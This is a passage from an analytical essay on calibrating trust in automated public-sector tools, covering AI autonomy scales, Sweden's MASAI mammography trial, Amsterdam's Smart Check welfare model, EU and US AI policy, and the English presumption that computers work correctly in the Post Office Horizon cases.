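Recent scales for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, follow the same pattern. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in only when the agent fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem, so the same level could describe both a user who reads every request and one who approves them all without reading.

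These scales also conflict with one another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets several side by side, including one from a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues. The "consultant" at Level 2 of that scale is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, whereas the "consultant" at Level 3 of the 2025 scale is a person whom the agent asks for advice. Two officials could agree to buy a "consultant-level" agent and expect opposite divisions of labour. *Defining AI Agents* also reports that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places two existing research systems at its highest level, so the two papers probably define full autonomy differently.

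The remaining schemes classify the use or its setting. *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024), written for the US standards institute NIST, sorts human-AI activities by intended outcome, regardless of technique or field. A hospital and a benefits office can use it to give similar activities the same names, but it doesn't assess how well either tool performs. NIST has since drafted a separate framework for testing and evaluating AI systems, and took comments on it until 6 October 2026.

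The OECD's 2022 framework is broader. It describes a system by the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model and its task, and includes whether people can opt out or challenge an output.

The EU's tiers sort AI uses by risk, from banned practices to uses with few or no special duties. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) discusses two legal uses of generative AI. A chatbot that gives people legal advice falls into the limited-risk tier, while a program that settles disputes in place of a judge is high-risk. The distinction seems sensible, but it leaves out what would happen without the tool. For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to the chatbot may be no advice at all.

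| Scheme | What it classifies | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How far the computer decides and acts alone | How well the computer or the person does the task |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Automation of four separate functions, with criteria for judging a design | A named comparator, who bears errors, and appeal |
| SAE driving levels | Who drives and who must take over | Crash rates of cars and drivers |
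| Agent autonomy levels | The user's role | Whether the user performs it, and what errors cost |
| NIST use taxonomy | The purpose of the human-AI activity | Results for either side |
| OECD framework | People affected, setting, data, model and task | The results of a named alternative |
| EU risk tiers | The danger of an intended use | The harm of not using the tool |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Six kinds of risk in collaboration | Benefits, and the risks of working without AI |

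None of the eight schemes requires anyone to record how well people do the same task without the tool. A benefits office could classify its fraud score under all eight and still not know whether to use it. Omissions like this aren't necessarily faults, since the schemes' designers mostly had other purposes, such as dividing up work or assigning legal duties.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial provides unusually good evidence for several rows of the matrix. Its researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two arms between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each examination. In the other arm, a program called Transpara scored each examination, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the program marked suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore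 compared two radiologists working without the program to one or two working with it, and didn't test the program alone.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result narrowly met that standard, as it is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

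Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both arms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the trial's detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

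Some of the extra sensitivity could come from overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports about 53,000 women in each arm, so the rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 75 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Any overdiagnoses among the 75 raise sensitivity without helping anyone and lead to unnecessary treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the opposite view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reassuring, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to matter, so later screening rounds will provide better evidence.

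In the matrix below, "no evidence" marks a cell that neither these reports nor Larsen and colleagues' study fills.

| Question | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides? | Transpara with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| Performance | 6.4 cancers found and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000; specificity 98.5% | 5.0 found and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000; specificity 98.5% |
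| Scalability and access | 44.2% less reading | Hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce |
| Opacity | No evidence | No evidence |
| Traceability | Two-year follow-up reveals missed cancers | The same |
| Improvement | Newer version gives more known cancers the top score | No evidence |
| Liability | No evidence | No evidence |
| Who bears errors? | Women with missed cancers, false alarms or needless treatment | The same |
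| Reversibility and appeal | Further tests can end a false alarm; nobody can undo a late diagnosis | The same |
| Correlated errors | In Norway, the older version gave the top score to 90 of 200 cancers that screening had missed | No evidence on the overlap between two readers |
| Can the user check? | Radiologists see the image and the marked areas | Radiologists see the image |
| Loss of skill | No evidence | Not applicable |
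| Version and date | Transpara 1.7; women screened 2021–2022 | Swedish radiologists, same period |

The row on correlated errors suggests that the program and radiologists make partly different errors. The older version gave a top score to almost half of the cancers that Norwegian screening had missed, but a lower score to 95 of the 737 that screening had found. Their errors may overlap more in practice, because a radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully.

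Lobel's point about scarcity applies here too. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading, but several countries struggle to sustain it. Sweden's matrix uses the wrong comparator for a country that can provide only one reader per examination.

The interval cancer results are also for an older version of the software. Its successor, Transpara 2.1, became available to clinics in December 2024, 13 months before those results were published. A hospital that buys version 2.1 now has trial evidence about the earlier version and Norwegian evidence about how the two versions score old images.

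### Amsterdam's "Smart Check"

Amsterdam's welfare office tried to build a fair model for detecting fraud and compared it with its caseworkers. Caseworkers decide which benefit applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to flag fewer people and be right more often. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age.

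The city obtained data on wrongful flags for different groups of applicants, from both the model and its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Applicants flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
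| False positive share | Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. The figures imply that city staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data to need investigating, but only 47% of the Dutch ones. When such rates differ, no model that makes false accusations can treat the groups equally on every measure. If it flagged the same share of each group, and the same share of those flags were wrong, it would wrongly flag the same number of people per 100 applicants in each group. But because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were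 blameless, each blameless non-Dutch applicant would face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged.

Lighthouse Reports says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. That claim is too strong, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. The labels are also uncertain. The city admitted that deciding who needed investigating was open to interpretation, so the staff's own bias may explain part of the difference between 60% and 47%.

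The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. If it had wrongly flagged exactly 15 of every 100 applicants in each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had about a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for an innocent Dutch applicant. Someone who judges fairness by the risk to each innocent person would call that unfair.

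Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city's data scientists gave some training cases more weight than others, which removed most of the model's bias against migrants in tests. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. In 2023, the city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than before and was right about as often as caseworkers. Like the caseworkers, it now wrongly flagged women more often than men (by 22%) and Dutch nationals more often than others.

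The sources disagree about what the pilot can show. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application that the model scored, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, leaving no caseworker decisions to compare it with. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, may explain the difference, because it says that staff checked the model's labels afterwards. Someone who already knows the label isn't giving an independent second opinion, so the pilot probably couldn't provide a like-for-like comparison.

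In this matrix, "no evidence" marks a cell that none of the three sources fills.

| Question | Smart Check | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides? | Model picks applications for staff to check | Caseworkers pick applications for investigators |
| Performance | 20% more accurate in tests; no better in the pilot | More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing |
| Scalability and access | Over €500,000 to develop; running costs unknown | No evidence |
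| Opacity | 15 known factors in a readable model | No evidence |
| Traceability | Outsiders could analyse errors by group, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own results | City measured bias for comparison with the model |
| Improvement | Correction worked in tests, then bias returned in reverse | No systematic attempt, according to an outside consultant |
| Liability | No evidence | No evidence |
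| Who bears errors? | Wrongly investigated applicants; women and Dutch nationals more often in the pilot | Wrongly investigated applicants; women and Dutch nationals more often |
| Reversibility and appeal | Staff checked flags first; time to correct mistakes unknown | No evidence |
| Correlated errors | No evidence | No evidence |
| Can the user check? | Yes, by an intrusive investigation | The same |
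| Loss of skill | No evidence | Not applicable |
| Version and date | Reweighted model, 2023 | Staff before the pilot |

In November 2023 the city ended the project. The official in charge later said he couldn't have justified an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. The decision may have been right, since the model cost money and did no better in the pilot. But the matrix shows that bias alone couldn't justify the decision, because nobody had established whether the model or the caseworkers were more biased on the same applications.

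The Municipality of Amsterdam last changed its register entry for the model in September 2025. The entry marks the model as out of use but still includes the claim that the model can judge which applications need investigating better than staff can. Readers need the date of the evidence for that claim to know that the claim came before the pilot.

### A list of questions instead of a single score

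Adding up the rows to give each tool a mark out of 100 would mislead, because even the results within one row may not be comparable. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined three trials and found a cancer detection ratio of 1.13 in favor of AI, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but it advises against using that figure because the trials addressed different questions. MASAI used AI to support radiologists in place of standard double reading. A second Swedish trial replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and a Korean study gave AI to radiologists who read alone. A hospital needs the result for the arrangement it is considering, which the combined figure does not provide.

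A score for the whole matrix would also have to convert a late cancer diagnosis, an hour of a radiologist's time and a right to compensation into the same unit. Some people think this is impossible in principle. Amsterdam's Participation Council, 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, wrote in 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They called it disproportionate given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Someone who thinks the city has no right to profile her would still object after a 20% gain in accuracy.

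*Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch research report, says that lawyers and data scientists often still can't tell where statistical fairness measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination. Several official handbooks, including one that Amsterdam wrote in 2022, haven't resolved this. A model could therefore equalise the false positive share and still break the law.

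A list of questions can include such objections without assigning them a number. A city could record that profiling needs a legal basis, and treat that as a condition the tool must meet before anyone weighs the other rows. Some defenders of rights will dislike seeing a right listed as one row in thirteen, beside the cost per claim. I think their objection is partly justified, because a busy official may skim past that row, so such conditions should come first.

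A harder objection is that categories favour the views of whoever writes them. Lobel, who wants more automation, included scalability, traceability and improvement, and software often does well on all three. My additions lean the other way, since loss of skill counts mainly against machines. Kieslich and colleagues point out that EU law leaves companies to do most risk assessments of their own systems and doesn't require them to consult the people affected. Their survey of 488 German citizens is one way to collect concerns that experts might miss.

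When Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, the council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but not to look beyond the question of whom to investigate. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. A council member wondered whether the money could have paid for staff to talk to people in person. Neither option appears in the matrix above, which compares two ways of choosing whom to investigate. Letting affected people propose alternatives for comparison before testing begins would help more than inviting comments on a model that the city has already decided to build.

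A general list also loses detail. A false positive in breast screening means further tests and some frightening days, while in Amsterdam's welfare system it could mean an unannounced visit from an investigator. Kieslich and colleagues cite research suggesting that many risk metrics discard this kind of context. The remedy is for every field to answer the same questions but choose its own measurements. Every office would have to say who bears each error, but a hospital would count interval cancers and a welfare office would count delayed payments.

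Nobody can then use the answers to judge whether Transpara is more trustworthy than Smart Check, and nobody needs to choose between them. The list of blank rows does transfer between fields. Both matrices have nothing under liability, although a hospital or a city could start to fill that row by asking its lawyers who would pay.

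## How governments moved from raising trust to asking whether it is deserved

A government can encourage people to trust automated tools without comparing those tools with the alternatives. It may want more trust so that the tools are adopted, since a cancer-screening program can find cancers only if hospitals use it. Or it may want well-placed trust, which means that people trust the tools that deserve it and refuse the others. A government with either aim would tell a wary clerk that the fraud-scoring tool she uses had done well in a fair test, but only a government that wanted well-placed trust would have a reason to tell her if it had done badly.

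Since 2019, European and American officials have written a great deal about trustworthiness, but most of their documents still promise wider adoption too.

### O'Neill's argument against "more trust"

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher and member of the House of Lords, was discussing public life in general when she wrote in *How to trust intelligently* (O'Neill, 2013) that sensible people want to place their trust and mistrust where each is deserved. In the accompanying talk, she called the aim of simply having more trust "stupid".

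O'Neill's argument starts with people who trusted too much. Bernard Madoff stole the savings his investors gave him. More trust would have increased their losses, so whether a rise in trust is good depends on who receives it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she argues that the proper aim is trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". To place it well, people have to judge whether someone is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand.

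In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill argues that we need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that we don't need it where we have proof. Some well-placed trust will therefore end in disappointment.

Her view also implies a limit on what a government can do. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* points out that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party gives or withholds it. A good audit can show who is trustworthy and who isn't, and so give people reasons to trust or refuse. The lecture adds that misplaced trust is valuable only to those who want to dupe others. The supplier of a bad fraud score, for instance, gains from every office that trusts the score.

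Judging trustworthiness takes time and skill. A benefits claimant can't audit the fraud score that flagged her, so someone else has to, and she must then decide whether to trust the auditor. Official measurements can also mislead. In a Times Higher Education interview about universities, Onora O'Neill complains that metrics "sound wonderful but create perverse incentives". If an office rewarded clerks for agreeing with the fraud score, they would probably agree more often, but the office wouldn't learn whether the flags they agreed with were right.

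O'Neill's aim covers both errors that concern Lobel, since a patient who refuses an excellent program has misplaced her mistrust. But it doesn't provide the methods Lobel wants for telling an excellent program from a poor one.

### Why a survey can't show that trust is too low

Governments have reason to worry about low trust. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 48,000 people took part, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 83% expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, but only 46% were willing to trust it. A minister could conclude that people are missing out on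 benefits they expect.

Americans are also wary of AI. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. But concern isn't the same as distrust, since someone may think a hiring program is accurate and still worry about what it will do to her job.

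These figures, like the scores for Spain and Malaysia, can't show by themselves that trust is too low. "AI" covers both excellent and dreadful programs, so no single level of trust is right for all of them. Suppose two towns each have a good diagnostic program and a bad one. Everybody in the first town trusts only the good program, and everybody in the second trusts only the bad one. A survey that averaged trust across both programs would find 50% in each town, even though only the first town trusts the right program.

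The Melbourne survey also found signs of over-reliance. The New Times reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and that 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. These two figures probably cover only people who use AI at work, so they can't be subtracted from the 46%. Skipping a check isn't always wrong, since checking a trivial email may be more trouble than an error in it would be. But a campaign to raise trust could make unchecked mistakes more common. The same survey found that 70% think AI needs regulation, which a government could provide without urging people to trust AI more.

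### The European Union: trustworthiness for the sake of uptake

The European Commission's expert group, which Ryan criticised for speaking of trust in technology, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. They were voluntary, so companies could ignore them.

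In its 2020 *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission proposed binding rules to create an "ecosystem of trust". It called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of digital technology. So the Commission wanted tools to deserve trust partly so that more people would use them.

The AI Act of 2024 kept both aims. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a negotiating text for the law that amended it, restates the Act's purpose of promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Because this purpose covers only "trustworthy" AI, it doesn't commit the EU to spreading tools that deserve no trust. Three articles of the Act affect how well the people who work with a tool can judge it.

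Article 4 concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as including awareness of both the opportunities and the risks of AI. The original version required companies and public bodies that supplied or used AI to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

Article 13 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. Suppliers must make these systems transparent enough for an office using them to interpret the output and "use it appropriately". The instructions must include the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A clerk could use these figures to estimate how likely the system is to be right when it flags a case.

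Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

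The Act contains no matching warning about under-reliance, where an overseer mistakenly overrides the system. The phrases "use it appropriately" and "correctly interpret" could cover a clerk who wrongly rejects good advice, and Article 4's mention of opportunities gives slight support to that reading. But every specific power in Article 14 helps the overseer rely on the system less. The omission could matter, because most judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm.

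The omission is understandable because the Act is mainly a product safety law, and such laws usually regulate the harm a product causes rather than the harm of not buying it. Lawmakers also included human reviewers to catch the machine's errors, so they worried about reviewers who stop checking. An office could still make up for the omission by recording which overrides turned out to be right.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

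According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the EU amended the Act with Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed removing companies' literacy duty and instead telling governments to encourage literacy. The final law keeps a weaker version of the duty. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), organisations must still take measures to support their staff's literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

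The main change to Articles 13 and 14 is when they start to apply:

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for listed uses such as benefits and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

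The online guide *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* warns readers not to think the whole Act was delayed, because the Omnibus also added two prohibited practices and rolled back "nothing already in force". The warning is fair, but the claim that nothing in force was rolled back is hard to reconcile with the change to Article 4, which had already applied for more than a year.

Another change could help offices find out whether a tool deserves trust. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the Omnibus gives organisations a wider legal basis for processing sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Amsterdam could compare its model's errors for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants only because it had data on nationality. Other offices may need data on ethnicity or health to make similar comparisons, and people may reasonably fear what else an office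 will do with that data.

### The charge that acceptable risk isn't trustworthiness

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act sorts AI by risk and requires suppliers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". A system that passes then counts as trustworthy. Laux and his colleagues reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that this view of trust is too simple. They doubt that the EU can engineer citizens' trust in this way, and warn that people may trust the systems governments use more or less than those systems deserve.

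Suppose a supplier decides, without asking claimants, that it is acceptable for a fraud score to wrongly flag 5% of those who are honest. A claimant might have set the limit at 1%. Before she trusts the office that uses the score, she may also want to know whether the office answers appeals, whether it treated her neighbours fairly and whether it is using the score to cut spending.

AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* notes that the amended Act retains the risk-based approach, so the charge still applies after the Omnibus. But a risk test still improves on measuring public confidence alone, because someone has to examine the tool, and a tool with unacceptable risks can't be trustworthy for its task. Passing the test is not enough, however, to show that a tool is trustworthy.

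### American civil policy

American policy has also mixed the two aims. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a draft Brian Stanton and Theodore Jensen wrote for NIST, focused on how users see a system. They proposed that a user weighs nine characteristics, such as accuracy, security and explainability, by how much each matters for the task. Accuracy would count for more in a medical diagnosis than in a song recommendation. They argued for studying perception partly because showing that a system meets its technical requirements "won't ensure widespread adoption of AI".

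Their model may help to predict how much people will trust a system. It can't measure how much they should, because a supplier could raise the system's score for perceived trustworthiness with a better advertisement. A government could use the model to correct people's false impressions or to exploit them.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) gives more weight to whether the system deserves trust. It aims to "promote trustworthy and responsible development and use of AI systems". NIST lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including validity, safety and fairness, and warns that organisations usually have to trade some off against others. It also advises them to understand a system's expected benefits and costs "compared with appropriate benchmarks". An office could use its clerks' record as a benchmark, which would give Lobel much of the comparison she wants. But the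 framework is voluntary, and the office chooses the benchmark.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its title, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, presents trust as a way to speed adoption, but its detailed rules do more to make that trust deserved. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them afterwards, train the staff who operate them and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver.

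A system is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions" with significant effects on rights or safety. This definition could let an agency argue that the strict rules don't apply to a fraud score because it is only one of several things its clerks consider. But if the clerks follow the score in nearly every case, it is a principal basis in practice, regardless of the official procedure. To find out, the agency would need to measure how much the clerks rely on the score.

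The National Policy Framework of 2026 followed a December 2025 executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy to sustain American dominance in AI. That wording favors faster development and use. Fewer conflicting state laws might make both good and bad tools cheaper to offer, but that would not help users tell which kind they have.

### Why soldiers need calibrated trust

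Military policymakers have had strong reason to worry about both too much trust and too little, because either can kill their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operators had been "trained to trust the system's software", as they would need to under heavy missile attack. That trust was dangerous in a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights, but crews who always overrode the system might have let a real missile through.

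The Pentagon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) sets the aim of "justified confidence" in AI systems. Under the strategy, training, testing and monitoring should support operators' trust. The word "justified" rules out raising confidence for its own sake, so the aim is close to calibrated trust as Lee and See defined it. But the strategy also aims to bring AI into use faster, and a commander under pressure to do that may be tempted to trust a system without enough evidence to justify it.

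A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive leaves open how much judgment is appropriate. This flexibility is sensible because an operator has seconds to stop an incoming missile but may have hours to choose a building as a target. However, it also means that two officers could apply the same rule to one weapon and reach opposite conclusions.

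### The English presumption that computers work

A legal rule can decide in advance how much courts should rely on computers. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Without such evidence, the court must proceed as if the computer worked, even if the judge doubts it.

The rule used to be almost the reverse. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who wanted to use a statement produced by a computer had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer was working properly or any fault hadn't affected the statement. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Parliament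 agreed, and the presumption replaced section 69 in 2000. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office was among those who had asked for the change, and prosecutions could fail under the old rule because the evidence didn't meet its technical requirements.

From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, using records from an accounting system called Horizon that appeared to show missing money. According to the Law Gazette, more than 900 had been convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting by 2015. In a civil case in 2019, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash the convictions.

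In principle, a defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that the software might have been faulty, and the prosecution would then have to prove that it had worked. But Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains that Horizon's users couldn't see its bugs and had no means of producing the evidence they needed, a challenge it calls "usually insurmountable" for defendants. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, takes the convictions as proof that the Law Commission was wrong to think the new rule would work fairly.

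The fact that most computers work most of the time isn't enough to convict someone, though it makes the presumption tempting. Suppose that in one month a system wrongly reports a shortfall at one branch out of 10,000, while staff steal from two others, and nothing else causes shortfalls. The system is right about 9,999 branches, but one of the three shortfalls it reports is false, so the chance that any one of them reflects a theft is two in three. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a thief, the decision rule used earlier for fraud flags requires a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, to convict.

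The presumption wasn't the only cause of the scandal. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and pointed out that no change to the presumption can stop people misleading a court. But the presumption made those failures more damaging. When a defendant must first produce evidence of a fault, a prosecutor can win by withholding the error records. If the prosecutor had to show that the system worked, missing records would weaken the prosecution's case.

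### Where reform stands

Returning to section 69 could delay trials or let guilty people go free, because almost every prosecution now includes some digital material and the rule would require proof about every phone and camera. In January 2025 the ministry therefore asked for evidence on a narrower change. It would cover material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, but not material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs.

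The boundary is awkward in places. The ministry would exclude breathalyser readouts, although a breathalyser calculates a result rather than simply recording one. A better reason to treat it differently from Horizon is that the police may use only types of evidential breathalyser that the government has approved, which gives a court some evidence about the device before a trial begins. A fraud score would probably fall within the reform, so a claimant facing prosecution because of one could benefit.

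The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and campaigners then tried to change the law through Parliament. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) describes an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Beamish saying on 10 March that he thought the government had put the problem in the "too hard to deal with" category. He and other peers still thanked the minister for working with them. They expected her to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, though they recognised that this would leave the presumption in place.

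On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record members' concerns about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. The draft was meant to make lawyers comply with existing laws on business records and on machine output that depends on information people supply. Under the second law, a prosecutor must prove that this information was accurate. Horizon could turn accurate entries into a false shortfall, so better compliance with that law alone wouldn't have exposed its bugs.

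Meanwhile, the first appeal over Capture, an earlier Post Office program, was heading to the Court of Appeal. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing it, although the government had agreed to compensate people harmed by Capture. The woman in one Capture case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could dispute a computer's output "without having proper access to the system". One answer would be to let the prosecution rely on the presumption only after handing over the system's error records. A defendant could then examine the records, although she might still need an expert to interpret them.

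## Whether disclosure, explanation, human review and training calibrate trust

Error records could help a defendant show that a particular output was wrong. Most government measures for people who use automated tools, or are affected by their decisions, are less specific. Laws require offices to disclose that a machine is involved, to explain its output, to have a person review it or to train their staff. Any of these could calibrate trust by helping people tell good output from bad, but it could also just make them follow all output more often or less often.

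As the example of the 100 claims showed, making people follow a tool more often reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. In an experiment Lobel describes, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, and blamed it less for an accident that another driver caused, even though these features don't indicate how well a car drives.

### Telling people that a machine is involved

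Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Suppliers must also mark AI-generated images, sound and text so that software can detect them, and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must say so. These rules don't apply to a system that scores claims for fraud without interacting with claimants, but a separate duty in the Act covers high-risk tools that help to decide people's cases.

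Under Quebec's 2021 law, an organisation must tell a person when it uses personal information to decide their case entirely by automated means. If the person asks, it must also give the main reasons and let them put their case to a staff member who can review the decision. These duties apply only to entirely automated decisions, so an organisation could avoid them by having a clerk sign off on each decision.

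Lobel, in *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?*, argues against a general right to know. She lists seven reasons for wanting disclosure: dignity, control, trust, authenticity, privacy, the experience of art, and ownership. Disclosure may serve some of these interests and harm others. It may also make a diagnosis less accurate, for example, if a doctor ignores good advice because she is told it came from a machine. Lobel wants lawmakers to decide case by case whether to require disclosure, using evidence of its effects. She treats labels on images as a separate question and is more sympathetic to targeted rules for deepfakes in election campaigns.

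Part of her evidence is a study in which people made twenty forecasts with help from an adviser. They trusted an automated adviser less if it had replaced a human than if it had been there from the start, and they rated its advice lower. When a human replaced the machine, they rated the advice higher. An office that announces that a program will replace its clerks may therefore cause distrust unrelated to the program's quality.

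Her main example is *Do as AI say*, a study by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021). They showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading such images. Each physician saw eight cases online, with a short note about the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some physicians were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The physicians rated the advice and then gave their own diagnosis.

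| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rated advice lower if it had the AI label | Yes | No significant difference |
| Diagnosed differently if it had the AI label | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected the wrong advice both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

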